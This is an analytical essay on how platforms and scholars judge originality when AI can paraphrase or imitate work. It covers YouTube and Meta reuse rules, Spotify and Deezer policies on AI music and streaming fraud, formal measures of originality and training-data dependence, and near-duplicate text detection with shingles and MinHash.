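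The poster can make the compilation acceptable by adding a storyline and commentary, which YouTube's examples expressly allow. Alternatively, he could license footage that nobody had posted before. Facebook encourages this on its help page, and the footage would fall outside YouTube's definition of reused content, though reviewers might still want to know what part he played in making the video.

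### A voice-only essay channel

Suppose the flood essayist starts her own channel. She reads her essays over still photographs and never appears on screen. She wrote every word, so she is the sort of person the rules are supposed to reward.

Her videos should pass under YouTube's rules. The rule against readings covers only material that the creator did not write, and the rule against slideshows covers those with little or no narrative. Her difficulty is proving that the work is hers, because her videos may look much like videos scripted by a chatbot and read by a synthetic voice. Showing her face or explaining how she worked would help.

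On Facebook, the outcome depends on who made the images. If she took the photographs herself, the video is clearly her own. If she uses other people's clips, Meta's March definition calls for an on-screen presence, which she doesn't have. The help page accepts added commentary and information as an enhancement and, by MediaPost's account, doesn't require the creator to appear on screen. A reviewer could therefore reject her video under the March definition but accept it under the help page.

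Fstoppers noted reports that YouTube's recommendations now also favour human faces, which could hurt people who make everything themselves but stay off camera. A face is easy to check for but, as the flood video shows, it is a poor sign of who wrote the script.

### A face reading a model's paraphrase

In the flood video, someone else pasted the essay into a chatbot and reads the result aloud. If he does so on camera, YouTube's examples conflict. The example about readings counts against him, but YouTube also allows content that "primarily features the uploading creator", as his video would. In July 2026 YouTube moved the example about readings from the rule on mass-produced content to the rule on reused content, which also contains the other example. YouTube has not explained which of the two prevails.

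He should fail on substance, because he added only a face and a voice to somebody else's account, but in practice he would probably pass. A reviewer would see a person telling a story in sentences that appear nowhere else. Showing his face also removes most of the doubt about who made the video, which would count against a voice-only version. Facebook's definition favours him even more clearly, because he filmed the video himself and Meta's examples of low-value changes concern borders, captions and speed, not the wording of a script.

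So the essayist may have trouble with her own essays while the man who paraphrased one of them does not. This is the worst result of the three for the platforms' stated purpose, because he takes an audience that might have been hers, and viewers can't tell that he added almost nothing.

Comedians have faced a cruder version of the same problem. Bot Mutiny's *Comedians Say Meta Allows AI Accounts Copying Jokes* (2026) summarises a WIRED investigation into Instagram accounts where AI-generated women perform other people's material. One account, with 250,000 followers, used a joke by the stand-up comedian Julia Jasunas, including her "ums" and "ahs". Jasunas reported it for impersonation. She said Meta told her it broke no rule, because the character was not pretending to be her and was presenting the joke as its own. Meta was applying its impersonation rule, and it had written the March definition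 for Facebook, so the case does not directly test that definition. It does show that a platform can ban impersonating a comedian and still let accounts copy her material.

Mosseri replied to another of the comedians that banning AI content was not practical, but that Instagram should work out what to do about accounts that copy creators wholesale. In November 2026 Instagram began to offer "content protection", which Facebook already had. The tool searches for visual matches to an enrolled creator's videos and alerts her when it finds one (Hutchinson, *Meta expands content protection to Instagram*, 2026). She can then track the copy, add a link to her original or hide the copy. This takes the creator's permission into account, which the originality rules mostly do not.

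Visual matching would not have helped Jasunas, whose copier replaced the picture. According to Richardson (2026), in *At last! Instagram cracks down on the AI joke thieves*, Meta told reporters that it is separately testing "script detection" with a small number of creators, to find copies that keep the words and change the visuals. It plans to expand the test soon. Jasunas's joke would be a good candidate because the copy kept every word, whereas the flood script kept hardly any.

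## The measurement view: originality as distance from, or independence of, earlier works

Platform reviewers judge by eye whether a poster added anything, and a fluent paraphrase can get past them. Some scholars in law, economics and computer science think a calculation could help.

Some measures of originality assess distance, meaning how much a work differs from earlier ones. Others assess dependence, meaning whether anyone could have produced the work without a particular earlier one. The two can give opposite results. The poets in *Feist* happen to write identical poems, so there is no distance between their works, but neither poem depends on the other. A translated novel is far from its source in wording but wholly dependent on it. The flood script is more like the translation.

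### Scoring how common a work's elements are

Hacohen and Elkin-Koren's *Copyright Regenerated* (2024) starts from how courts already treat commonplace material. Stock scenes and conventional arrangements get little or no protection because no particular author originated them. Judges have only a rough sense of how common an arrangement is, but a generative model reproduces common patterns readily and rare ones only with detailed instructions.

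The two law professors illustrated this with Magritte's *The Son of Man*, which shows a man in a suit and hat with an apple in front of his face. They erased the apple and had Stable Diffusion fill the gap. It produced men's faces, and mostly still did when they added the artist's name and the painting's title to the prompt. By their reasoning, the apple is the original part of the composition.

To turn this into a score, they propose using a technique called textual inversion, which starts with a picture and searches for a prompt that makes an image generator reproduce it. The prompt consists of invented words, each a list of numbers that no person could read. The longer the prompt has to be, the higher the picture's originality score.

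In preliminary tests, one invented word was enough to reproduce a portrait of Barack Obama and Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. One word gave only a loose likeness of a rarer portrait, and results were worse for pictures outside the training data. A judge could use such scores as a sliding scale, requiring less similarity to prove infringement of a high-scoring work and more for a low-scoring one. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren don't claim that a score would settle a case.

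The *Starry Night* result points to a problem with this measure. The painting is easy for the generator because the internet is full of copies of it, not because Van Gogh painted a conventional sky. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren accept that a work can become less original over time, and would measure its originality at the time of the alleged infringement. They expect that Andy Warhol's portrait of the singer Prince would score low today, partly because so many artists have imitated Warhol. But a work would then lose protection as more people copied it, which would reward large-scale copying.

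This line of research rests on the hypothesis that a model trained on a huge collection is a reasonable proxy for the real world, according to *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026). Reposts weaken this hypothesis because a thousand copies of one picture affect the model much as pictures by a thousand artists with the same idea would.

### Comparing whole bodies of work

In *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that comparing works one pair at a time makes little sense for a model that can produce endless outputs, because any one of them may resemble an earlier work by chance. They compare whole bodies of work instead.

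Their method first uses software to convert each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures with similar subjects and styles get similar lists. It then scores the similarity of every pair from 0 to 1 and calculates

difference = (average similarity within group A) + (average similarity within group B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

Suppose the pictures within each group have an average similarity of 0.8, and pictures from different groups average 0.5. The difference is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.6. If the average between groups were also 0.8, the difference would be zero. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle all the pictures into two random groups, recalculate, and repeat this 500 times. They count the two sources as distinct if fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one.

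They applied this to human art in ten styles and to imitations from two early image generators, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion. The human and AI pictures were distinct in every style, and six to ten pictures from each source were usually enough to detect the difference. In an earlier study of the same collection, people could tell the AI pictures from the human ones only about 58% of the time.

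Images from later generators differed more from human art. Across all ten styles together, the difference rose from 0.078 for Latent Diffusion, released in 2021, to 0.169 for FLUX-Krea, released in July 2025. The researchers also compared 200 of Monet's water lily paintings with 200 imitations from each generator. That difference rose from 0.181 for Latent Diffusion to 0.545 for FLUX, then fell slightly to 0.501 for FLUX-Krea, whose developers had tuned it for artistic style.

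Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the generators mostly blend what they have learned instead of reproducing it. They argue that if a generator only reproduced its training pictures, its output should be statistically indistinguishable from human art.

Their robustness checks undercut this inference. They added random noise to human paintings and compared the results with the clean originals. At the two heaviest noise settings, the groups were statistically distinct in all three styles they tried, though every noisy picture was a copy. So a body of work can be statistically distinct and contain nothing original. The newer generators' images also tend to look photographic, which might explain much of their distance from paintings.

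The size of the difference also depends heavily on the software that converts pictures into numbers. Between human art and Stable Diffusion's images, the average difference over ten styles was 0.235 with a general-purpose converter, 0.145 with one tuned to human perception and 0.047 with Stable Diffusion's own. Another analysis, which first compressed the numbers, gave 0.837. All of these differences were statistically significant, but a court measuring how far apart two bodies of work are would get a different answer from each method.

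### An audit for close copies

Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that a generator whose output is mostly distinct can still copy occasionally. They therefore took 2,500 images from each of the two early generators and found the closest match to each image among 2,500 human works. They measured similarity in three ways, covering subject and style, pixel structure, and how alike two pictures look to people.

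To decide what counted as too close, they matched each human work with its nearest neighbour in the same style and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of similarity, so that only 1% of human works were that close to another. If the AI images resembled the human works only as much as human works resemble each other, about 25 images per generator would cross the threshold by chance.

None of the Stable Diffusion images crossed it, but seven of the Latent Diffusion images did. The researchers looked at all seven and found that each showed a different subject from its match. Five had matched the same religious scene by Correggio, apparently because of its warm colours and soft textures.

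The threshold is the most useful part of this work for enforcement. Painters who work in the same style resemble each other without copying, and a rule that ignored this would flag honest artists. A threshold based on independent human works allows for some of this resemblance.

The low counts are weaker evidence about copying. Mukherjee and Chang did not have the generators' training data, so they used the 2,500 human works instead, and the audit would have missed a copy of any other work. The expected figure of 25 is also misleading. Their other test had shown that AI pictures differ from human art as a group, so an AI picture will rarely have a close neighbour among the human works.

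### Could the model have made it without the work?

In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, the economists Liang and Lu (2026) propose that an AI output infringes on an existing work if the system could not have generated it without that work in its training data, regardless of how closely the two resemble each other. They had ChatGPT imitate Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* in a short scene where a woman and a boy stop at a bridge and then walk on. The passage doesn't appear in the novel, but the imitation is obvious. American copyright law would normally permit it because the law does not protect style. Under Liang and Lu's rule, it would infringe if the model could not have written it without *The Road*.

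Their claim is narrower than the artists' claim in *Andersen v. Stability AI*. Under their claim, an output infringes only the works it could not have been produced without.

In their mathematical model, each work is a point in space, and a generator is a rule that takes a collection of works and returns everything it could make from them. The rule must be a closure operator, which means that its output always includes the original works, adding works never reduces what it can make, and running it on its own output produces nothing new. A simple example is a generator that can blend existing works to make anything that lies between them.

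Suppose three essays sit at −1, 0 and 1 on a scale from plain to lyrical. The blending generator can produce anything from −1 to 1. Without the plain essay, it can produce only outputs from 0 to 1, and without the lyrical one, only outputs from −1 to 0. Removing the middle essay changes nothing, because the generator can still blend the other two. The output at 0 is the only one it can produce whichever essay is removed, so it is the only permissible output.

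If the three works instead form a triangle, no output is permissible, because removing any corner leaves the generator with only the opposite side, and the three sides have no point in common. Adding a fourth work that completes a square makes one output permissible, the point where the diagonals cross. In general, blending guarantees at least one permissible output when there are at least two more works than dimensions.

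The example with three essays has an odd consequence, because the permissible output at 0 is identical to the middle essay. A generator that reprinted this essay word for word would not infringe, since it could have arrived at the same text by blending the other two. Liang and Lu accept that an output can closely resemble a work and still be permissible. (Real essays differ in so many ways that an exact match from blending is unlikely.)

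Courts instead look at what actually happened. Google wrote its own version of some of Oracle's Java code and kept its programmers from seeing the original. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren doubt that Google would have fared as well if the programmers had seen the code, even if Google could prove that they could have written their version without it.

An infringing output can also open a loophole if someone publishes it and a developer adds it to the next model's training data, because the new model can then produce similar outputs without the original work. Liang and Lu prove that adding an infringing output to the collection always enlarges the set of permissible outputs. If the flood script ended up in a training set, a later model could paraphrase it, and the essay would no longer be essential.

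### Crowded genres and rare breakthroughs

Liang and Lu also examine how the share of possible outputs that are permissible changes as the collection grows. The result depends on how often someone produces a work far outside everything before it. In a light-tailed field, such as one where works follow a bell curve, extreme works are very rare. The permissible share then approaches 100%, because the generator can almost always reach the same output another way.

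In a heavy-tailed field, however large the collection of works gets, a new breakthrough may still arrive and account for much of the range a blending generator can reach. Suppose works lie on a scale that starts near zero. If the two highest are at 9.8 and 10, the generator can still reach about 98% of the range without the top work. If they are at 10 and 50, it can reach only about 20% without the top work, so most of what it can generate depends on a single work.

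Liang and Lu suggest that literary fiction and avant-garde art may be heavy-tailed, while genre fiction and commercial films may be light-tailed. A romance novelist could therefore lose any individual claim as her genre grows, even if models imitate the genre well enough to take her readers. Authors can have a stronger claim if they sue together, because removing all their books at once may leave gaps that removing each book separately would not. But Liang and Lu conjecture that in a light-tailed field the claims of any group of limited size would fade too.

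The result assumes that new works arrive independently, with the same odds each time, but authors respond to each other and to the market. Liang and Lu think that creators who expect AI to use their work might deliberately move towards the frontier, which would make a field more heavy-tailed.

Applying the criterion to a real dispute is hard. The direct method is to retrain the model without the disputed work, which usually costs too much. Researchers are developing ways to approximate the effect of removing an item, and an expert could also check whether models trained without the work produce similar outputs. These methods require knowing what was in the training data, which many companies keep secret.

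### Near access-freeness

A developer does know what is in the training data, and could build in a guarantee before releasing the model. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, examines the earliest such proposal, which Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak called near access-freeness. It compares the released model with a "safe" model trained without a given copyrighted work. For every prompt and every output, it requires that

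chance under the released model ≤ 2^k × chance under the safe model.

A smaller k gives a stronger guarantee. If the safe model had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing something too close to the flood essay and k were 10, the released model's chance would be at most 1,024 times as high, or about one in a million.

Vyas and his co-authors also described how to build a model of this kind. A developer splits the training data in two and trains a model on each half. For every possible output, the combined model takes the lower of the two probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the essay is only in one half, the model trained on the other half should give it a very low probability, and so should the combined model. The method doesn't set a single k in advance, because the strength of the guarantee depends on the prompt. The guarantee is weak wherever the two models disagree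 sharply.

Cohen, a computer scientist, shows that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still reproduce its training data. He constructs models whose answers are almost as random as coin tosses but slightly biased by the training data. Each answer reveals very little, so k can be as small as the developer likes. But because the guarantee covers one prompt at a time, a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct all of the training data.

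His other construction exploits the data-splitting method. Suppose that each of the two models looks up any description of a work's ideas and returns the stored text if it has one. Given a description of the flood essay, the model trained on the half that includes the essay returns it every time and gives every other text a probability of zero. The other model gives the essay a tiny probability. The method takes the lower of the two probabilities for each text, which leaves the essay with a tiny probability and everything else with zero. It then scales the results to total 100%, so the essay's probability becomes 100%. The user gets a verbatim copy by describing ideas that copyright does not protect.

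Cohen's examples show that near access-freeness alone does not guarantee protection. Nobody would train a commercial model the way these examples do, and Cohen says that the definition may still be useful in many natural settings.

Cohen also reports a legal objection by Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann that someone who copied a work from its owner can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Near access-freeness does little to address this objection if copies of the essay remain in the "safe" model's training data.

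### The clean room

Cohen's replacement borrows from reverse engineering, in which a company tells engineers what a product does but keeps the product from them. He imagines a "clean room" in which a developer has removed a copyrighted work from the training data, along with everything that stems from it, such as copies, translations and parodies.

This closes the loophole in Liang and Lu's criterion, because it would remove the flood script from the data along with the essay. It also deals with a puzzle from Hacohen and Elkin-Koren. Suppose a model trained on Warhol's portraits of Prince, but not on the Lynn Goldsmith photograph they were based on, generates something very like the photograph. Cohen would remove the portraits too. But deciding which works stem from which takes legal judgement.

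Cohen's guarantee protects users who do not themselves cause the copying. A user is blameless if, working with the clean-room model, she would produce something too close to the missing work with a probability of at most β. She may have seen the work elsewhere, as long as she would rarely copy it. Under the guarantee, a blameless user of the real model will copy with a probability of at most κ.

He proves that a developer can offer this guarantee under two conditions. The training method must satisfy differential privacy, which means adding randomness so that including or removing any one item barely changes the model. The data must also be "golden", meaning that at most one item stems from any copyrighted work. Differential privacy limits the influence of a single item, so ten parodies of the same essay in the training data would weaken the protection.

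Apart from a small extra term, the bound is

κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β,

where ε measures how much one item can affect the model and N is the number of copyrighted works that the data draws on. With ε = 5 and N = 20,000, the multiplier is about three million. A user whose β is one in a billion would then have a risk of at most 0.3%. At one in a million the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve either figure, so the value of the theorem depends on a number that nobody has measured. His own illustration, with 200,000 works, is more optimistic than the formula, apparently because it leaves out e^ε, which is about 148.

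Cohen concedes that building a golden collection large enough to train a major model from scratch is hopeless. He thinks a collection of tens of thousands of items might be feasible, and that could be enough to adapt an existing model to a particular task. Nobody, including the user, can check whether the user is blameless.

### Ideas, style and coincidence

Unlike copyright, dependence does not separate facts and ideas from expression. If a model learned from the essay alone that the river took the bridge at night, any output that reports this fact depends on the essay. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren's score has a similar difficulty, because a rare idea in ordinary words could look as original as an ordinary idea in rare words. Cohen leaves the courts to define both "ideas" and "substantial similarity" (the legal test for copying), which keeps his mathematics consistent with the law but does not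 resolve the hardest question in a paraphrase case.

Liang and Lu deliberately extend protection to style, since they think models can imitate an author closely enough to replace her. They also report the objection that exclusive rights over style would give creators control of broad territory and discourage later work. They propose their criterion as an addition to existing law, and suggest that it could also help decide when an author deserves credit or a share of the profits. It seems better suited to this second use, because a scholar who depends on a source for its facts cites it but doesn't owe its author a licence fee.

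Distance is easier to measure, since anyone with two sets of works can calculate it, but it can't distinguish a copyist from a poet who happened to write the same poem. Measuring dependence would in principle separate the two, but it requires knowing how the work was made, which outsiders usually can't observe. An enforcer without the training data can therefore measure only distance, which is less relevant to copyright.

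### What each would decide about the flood script

Hacohen and Elkin-Koren would score only the essay for originality. If it tells the story in the usual order with familiar images, it would score low, and the script would infringe only if it followed the essay very closely. An essay with an unusual structure would get more protection. They tested their method only on pictures, so a version for essays would need its own experiments.

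Mukherjee and Chang's test can't assess a single script. On text, it needed 7 to 15 patent abstracts from each technical field to tell the fields apart reliably. If the poster had a channel of paraphrases, a chatbot's habits of phrasing would probably make the paraphrases, as a group, distinct from the essayist's work, which would wrongly count in the poster's favour.

Their audit could do better by using independent accounts of the same flood as a baseline. An investigator could measure how closely those accounts resemble each other. They would all mention the river, the hour and the bridge, so sharing these details would not count against anyone. A script closer to the essay than 99% of the accounts are to their nearest neighbours would deserve further investigation. To run this test, the investigator would first have to know that the essay exists.

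Liang and Lu's criterion, read literally, does not cover the script, because it concerns training data and the poster put the essay in the prompt. If the prompt counted as part of the training data, the script would probably infringe, since the chatbot could hardly have followed the essay's argument step by step without seeing it. But a bare summary of the facts might also infringe if nobody else had reported the flood.

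Cohen's definition puts the responsibility on the poster. Because he pasted in the essay, he would have produced the same script with a model that had never been trained on the essay. If the script is too similar to the essay, he is not blameless and the guarantee does not cover him. The guarantee would cover the woman downstream if she asked a chatbot for a sentence about a flood and got the essayist's sentence because the essay was in the training data. Cohen would make the developer pay for that copying if the essay appeared too often in the data, which experts could check without reconstructing her prompt.

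## The view that rules should target disclosure and conduct instead

Enforcers rarely know enough to apply the tests of originality described so far. Supporters of the fourth view would instead write rules about what people do with a work, such as lying about who made it, imitating a singer without her consent, or faking an audience to collect royalties.

### Originality as a legal convention

Moldawer (2026) makes the most radical case against originality in *The Emperor's New Clothes of Originality in the Post-Authorial Era*. She compares originality to the emperor's garment in Hans Christian Andersen's tale because, in her view, people see it only where the law insists it exists.

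Moldawer traces the idea to German philosophers. Immanuel Kant thought of a book as the author speaking to readers, so an unauthorised publisher was speaking for the author without permission. J. G. Fichte held that writers express thoughts in their own distinctive form, and that nobody else can adopt the thoughts without changing that form. G. W. F. Hegel treated a work as an extension of its author's will, and so as property. Lawmakers could instead have followed David Hume, who explained belief by habit. On Moldawer's reading of Hume, authorship is a human practice that could have been different.

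Fichte's version doesn't fit chatbots well. He thought other people absorbed a writer's thoughts by putting them into a new form, but software can now put the flood essay into a new form in seconds for someone who has barely read it.

Moldawer also points to courts that disagree about similar facts. In one Chinese case, a designer called Feng generated pictures of children's chairs with Midjourney, and a company then sold chairs that looked much the same. The court denied her pictures copyright. In another, a court protected an image Lin had made with Midjourney, of half a heart whose reflection in water completes it. But Feng had entered simple prompts and kept no drafts, while Lin had refined the prompts and edited the result in Photoshop, so the judges may have been applying much the same standard to different evidence. Conventions can also be useful, as property boundaries are, so originality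 could be a convention and still be worth keeping.

American plaintiffs have found a way to sue AI companies without relying on originality. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to remove an author's name and similar details from a work when they know that this will help someone infringe. News publishers have used it to sue OpenAI, alleging that the company removed such details from articles before training ChatGPT on them. Under this law, they don't have to link a particular output to a particular article, which is hard to do. Judges of the same New York court disagreed within a month about whether removing the details caused a real injury.

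So far, the statute has been little help against paraphrase. In *Doe v. GitHub*, a federal judge in California rejected claims about the coding assistant Copilot because it usually altered the code it drew on. Under that reading, a chatbot that rewords the flood essay and drops the writer's name does not violate the statute, but one that reprints the essay without her name might.

### Conduct that a platform can check

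The practical argument holds whether or not originality is real. A music service can find out whether a singer agreed to a clone of her voice without deciding who wrote the song or whether it is good.

Much of Spotify's policy takes this approach. Its spokesperson told NPR that the company "doesn't police the tools artists use", according to Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay*. Under rules announced in September 2025, an uploader may imitate a real artist's voice, with or without AI, only with that artist's permission. A spam filter detects tactics such as mass uploads, duplicates and artificially short tracks, and Spotify stops recommending the uploaders who use them.

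Spotify said it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in the previous 12 months. The figure shows that a service can remove spam on a large scale without judging creativity, but Spotify did not say how many of the tracks came from AI models or how many it removed by mistake. It promised to introduce the new filter slowly to avoid penalising the wrong people.

### Fake listeners

Streaming fraud is a clear example of harm that doesn't depend on originality. According to the law firm Venable (2026), streaming services pool royalties and divide them according to use. If a service has $1,000 to share among 100,000 streams, each stream earns one cent. If someone adds 25,000 fake streams, each stream earns 0.8 cents, and the fraudster takes $200 that would have gone to other people. The loss is the same whether the fake streams are of an AI song or a recording of rain.

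AI makes the scheme cheaper to run. According to The Next Web (2026), fraudsters generate thousands of songs, upload them in bulk and buy bots to play them. Spreading the fake streams over many songs presumably makes them harder to notice. Deezer, a French streaming service with software that detects AI music, found that fully AI-generated tracks rose from about 10% of daily uploads in January 2025 to more than half in June 2026.

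People seldom listen to AI-generated tracks. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reported that they account for 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue.

Together, the figures support conduct rules better than the 85% alone. Even if AI tracks had 3% of all streams and 85% of those were fake, fake plays of AI tracks would be about 2.6% of all streams, while fake plays of every kind were 8%. So at least two-thirds of the fake plays were of music that Deezer had not identified as AI-generated, and a ban on AI music would have missed most of the fraud.

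One reason for caution about the 85% is that Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so its customers rarely come across them by accident and a larger share of the plays are fake. Another is that Deezer has a commercial interest in the problem, since it licenses its detection software to others (Deezer, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 2026). Its head of research, Manuel Moussallam, told NPR in 2025 that real listening had not grown as uploads increased.

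Deezer does not follow the conduct view consistently. By October 2026 it had kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of recommendations, including tracks with no link to fraud (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). It also plans to delete tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for several months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*). Deleting unplayed tracks only tidies the catalogue, since they take no royalties from anyone.

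### Labels for realistic fakes

Disclosure rules are meant to protect audiences, who often can't tell whether they are hearing AI-generated work. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 80% of 9,000 people in eight countries want labels on AI music. Some 74% of streaming users believed they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data put the share who did at 57%. The two percentages may describe different groups of people, but many listeners are probably mistaken.

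Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at Berkeley, compared labels disclosing AI use to food labels, which tell shoppers how much sugar a product contains without forbidding them to buy it. He would put the main duty to label on whoever uploads the work, just as food labelling rules put it on the manufacturer rather than the shop.

Instagram adopted a disclosure rule on December 2, 2026. *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that creators must label photorealistic AI images and videos, and realistic AI audio, that people could reasonably mistake for genuine recordings. Cartoons, other clearly stylised material and minor AI edits are exempt. Instagram stops recommending a post that breaks the rule and notifies its creator, who can make it eligible again by adding the label or winning an appeal. Accounts that keep breaking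 the rule risk losing recommendations altogether. A label does not itself reduce a post's reach.

Spotify's label applies to the performer rather than the recording. In 2025 the band The Velvet Sundown drew millions of streams before disclosing on its page that AI had composed and voiced all the music. It had broken no rule, because it was not pretending to be an existing artist. In August 2026 Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for profiles whose public identity appears to be a photorealistic invention. Artists can declare this themselves. Spotify also reviews profiles above a certain audience size, and artists can appeal its decision.

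Unlike Instagram, Spotify by default leaves acts labeled AI Personas out of its recommendations, even those that came forward voluntarily. Spotify had promised in 2025 not to demote tracks for disclosing how people made them, and it can say it has kept that promise because the label concerns the artist's identity. But an act that admits to being invented loses as much reach as one that Spotify catches, so it has little reason to come forward. Spotify says it wants to promote "authentic artists building careers in music", which is a preference about who should make music and goes beyond a rule against deceiving listeners.

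### Mass-produced pages on Google Search

In March 2024, Google Search replaced its spam rule about automatically generated content with a rule against "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. The new rule applies whether software, people or both wrote the pages, according to Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). Pages that break it may rank lower or disappear from the results.

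An advantage of this rule over one about AI is that Google can enforce it without knowing what wrote a page. It also covers some paraphrasing, since Google's examples include scraping other sites and disguising the text by translating it or swapping in synonyms. A site that ran a thousand essays through a chatbot could fall under the rule even if no sentence matched its source.

However, the rule is about purpose, which Google has to infer from the pages. Its description of the abuse refers to large amounts of "unoriginal content" with little or no value. Google also directs publishers who use AI to its instructions for search raters, which discuss pages with "little to no originality". According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, raters should give the lowest grade to mass-produced pages with no original content or added value,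 even if they are unsure how the pages were made. A lack of originality therefore still serves as evidence of spam. YouTube's test for templates with little variation has the same effect.

Supporters of conduct rules can reply that using a lack of originality as evidence is easier than defining originality. A rater only has to recognise pages that add nothing, and only when someone has published many of them, so a lone essayist with a conventional style is in no danger. Other signals, such as upload rates and fake streams, require no judgement of the content. This reply works well for fraud and bulk uploading, but less well for someone who posts a few competent paraphrases a week, because their behaviour isn't unusual.

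### Finding the missing labels

A platform can penalise missing labels only if it can find the material that should have had them. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* explains that in 2024 the platform began relying on creators to disclose their use of AI, and that it added automatic detection in May 2026. Instagram acknowledges that its systems miss some AI posts. Deezer's researchers acknowledge that their tool recognises songs only from certain generators and that people can get around it.

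Imperfect detection can still deter people who break the rule often. If Instagram caught one unlabelled post in five, an account that published ten of them would have an 89% chance of being caught at least once. This assumes that the chance of being caught is independent for each post, but a poster who finds an editing trick that evades the detector will probably evade it every time. The penalty for being caught once is also small, because adding the label restores the post, so deterrence depends heavily on how firmly Instagram treats repeat offenders. Harrison Dupré doubts Instagram's enforcement, noting that Meta has repeatedly failed to remove realistic AI videos depicting child abuse.

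Spotify has an easier task because it can ask artists for evidence that they exist, while a video platform can't easily determine whether a model drew part of a video.

### Who carries the burden

The burden of disclosure can fall mostly on honest people. In May 2024 Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on posts, partly based on signals that editing software embeds in files. Photographers complained that small Photoshop retouches triggered the label even when AI had left 99% of the picture unchanged, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024). A forger could avoid the label by removing the signal. Meta later changed the wording to "AI info".

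The December 2026 rule addresses part of the complaint by exempting minor edits, and Instagram now warns creators before they publish a file that contains such signals. Mistakes remain likely, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, quotes Instagram's admission that its systems "may not always get this right". If Instagram flags a photographer's genuine picture, she can wait for a review or regain her reach faster by adding a label she knows is false. The rule could therefore lead honest people to make false disclosures unless they have better proof, such as a signed record from the camera.

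### A disclosed paraphrase

The man who reads the paraphrased flood essay on camera would comply with most of these rules. Instagram would not require a label because his face and voice are real, and he isn't impersonating the essayist, buying streams or uploading in bulk. If he volunteered that a chatbot wrote his script, his viewers still wouldn't know about the essayist.

Some might reply that the rule should also require someone who turns another writer's essay into a video to disclose the source. Google already includes failure to cite the original among its examples of abusive scraping. Such a rule would target conduct, because the offence would be passing off someone else's work. A link would also let viewers read the essay and judge what the video maker added. But he would still have the writer's argument and probably the income from the video, and few viewers would follow the link.

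Supporters could also let copyright law deal with what the script took from the essayist. She could sue if it copied her expression, and if it copied only facts, she has lost nothing that the law gave her. This position is consistent, but it leaves her worse off than YouTube's originality rule does, since that rule at least gives a reviewer grounds to stop his pay.

*The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a Duke University paper, notes that human artists can't keep up with AI models because a model produces a song almost instantly, while a person may need days or weeks. Artists would face the same competition even if every AI song were accurately labeled. Moussallam's finding that few people choose to listen to AI music suggests that the danger is smaller than the number of uploads implies, at least on Deezer. Paraphrase is different because viewers do want to hear the essay's story, and the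 script gives it to them.

A platform could treat using her essay without permission as misconduct. It would then have to say how much a script may borrow before the poster needs to ask, so it would again have to judge what he added.

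## Whether copying can be found after paraphrase

A rule about how much a script may borrow works only if someone notices the borrowing. Sometimes the author does, as Julia Jasunas did when an AI-generated woman performed her joke. More often a platform relies on software that compares each upload with earlier works. The simplest software matches only identical files, and the most flexible compares meaning. Software that tolerates more change also flags more uploads that weren't copied.

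### Exact copies

A hash function is a formula that turns a file of any size into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and two different files practically never share one. A platform can therefore store a code for every known work and look up the code of each new upload almost instantly.

An exact hash is designed so that any change to a file, even an extra space in the flood essay, produces an unrelated code. It can therefore detect a re-uploaded file that is unchanged, but not the same picture saved at slightly lower quality.

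### Overlapping word sequences

Software can tolerate small changes to a text by cutting it into overlapping pieces. "The river rose in the night and took the bridge" has ten words, which give eight three-word sequences, from "the river rose" to "took the bridge". Suppose someone changes it to "The river rose in the night and carried off the bridge", which gives nine. The two sentences share five: "the river rose", "river rose in", "rose in the", "in the night" and "the night and". Between them they contain 8 + 9 − 5 = 12 distinct sequences. The usual score, called Jaccard similarity, is

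shared sequences ÷ distinct sequences in either text = 5 ÷ 12, or about 0.42.

When texts are scored by the three-word sequences they share, identical texts score 1. The paraphrase "Overnight the water climbed until the bridge was gone" shares no three-word sequence with the original, so it scores 0, the same as an unrelated sentence about tax law.

Counting single words doesn't help. The paraphrase shares only "the" and "bridge" with the original, 2 words out of 14, for a score of 0.14. A sentence that wasn't copied, "The bridge reopened in the spring", shares 3 out of 10 and scores 0.30, so this method would rank it as the more likely copy.

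Comparing word sequences detects copying much better when a long text has been only lightly edited. Changing 20 scattered words in a 1,000-word essay alters at most 60 of its 998 three-word sequences, so the similarity score stays at about 0.89.

Comparing every upload with every stored essay would take too long, so large systems use a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function gives each sequence an effectively random number, and the software keeps only the smallest number for each text. The two flood sentences contain 12 different sequences between them, each equally likely to get the smallest number. The software keeps the same number for both sentences only if the smallest belongs to one of the five sequences they share. The chance of that is 5 in 12, which equals their Jaccard similarity.

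Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each text a list of 100 numbers, however long the text is. The share of positions at which two lists agree is an estimate of the similarity. To avoid comparing all the lists, the software can split each one into, say, 20 groups of five and examine only texts that agree on a whole group. For two texts with similarity s, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰.

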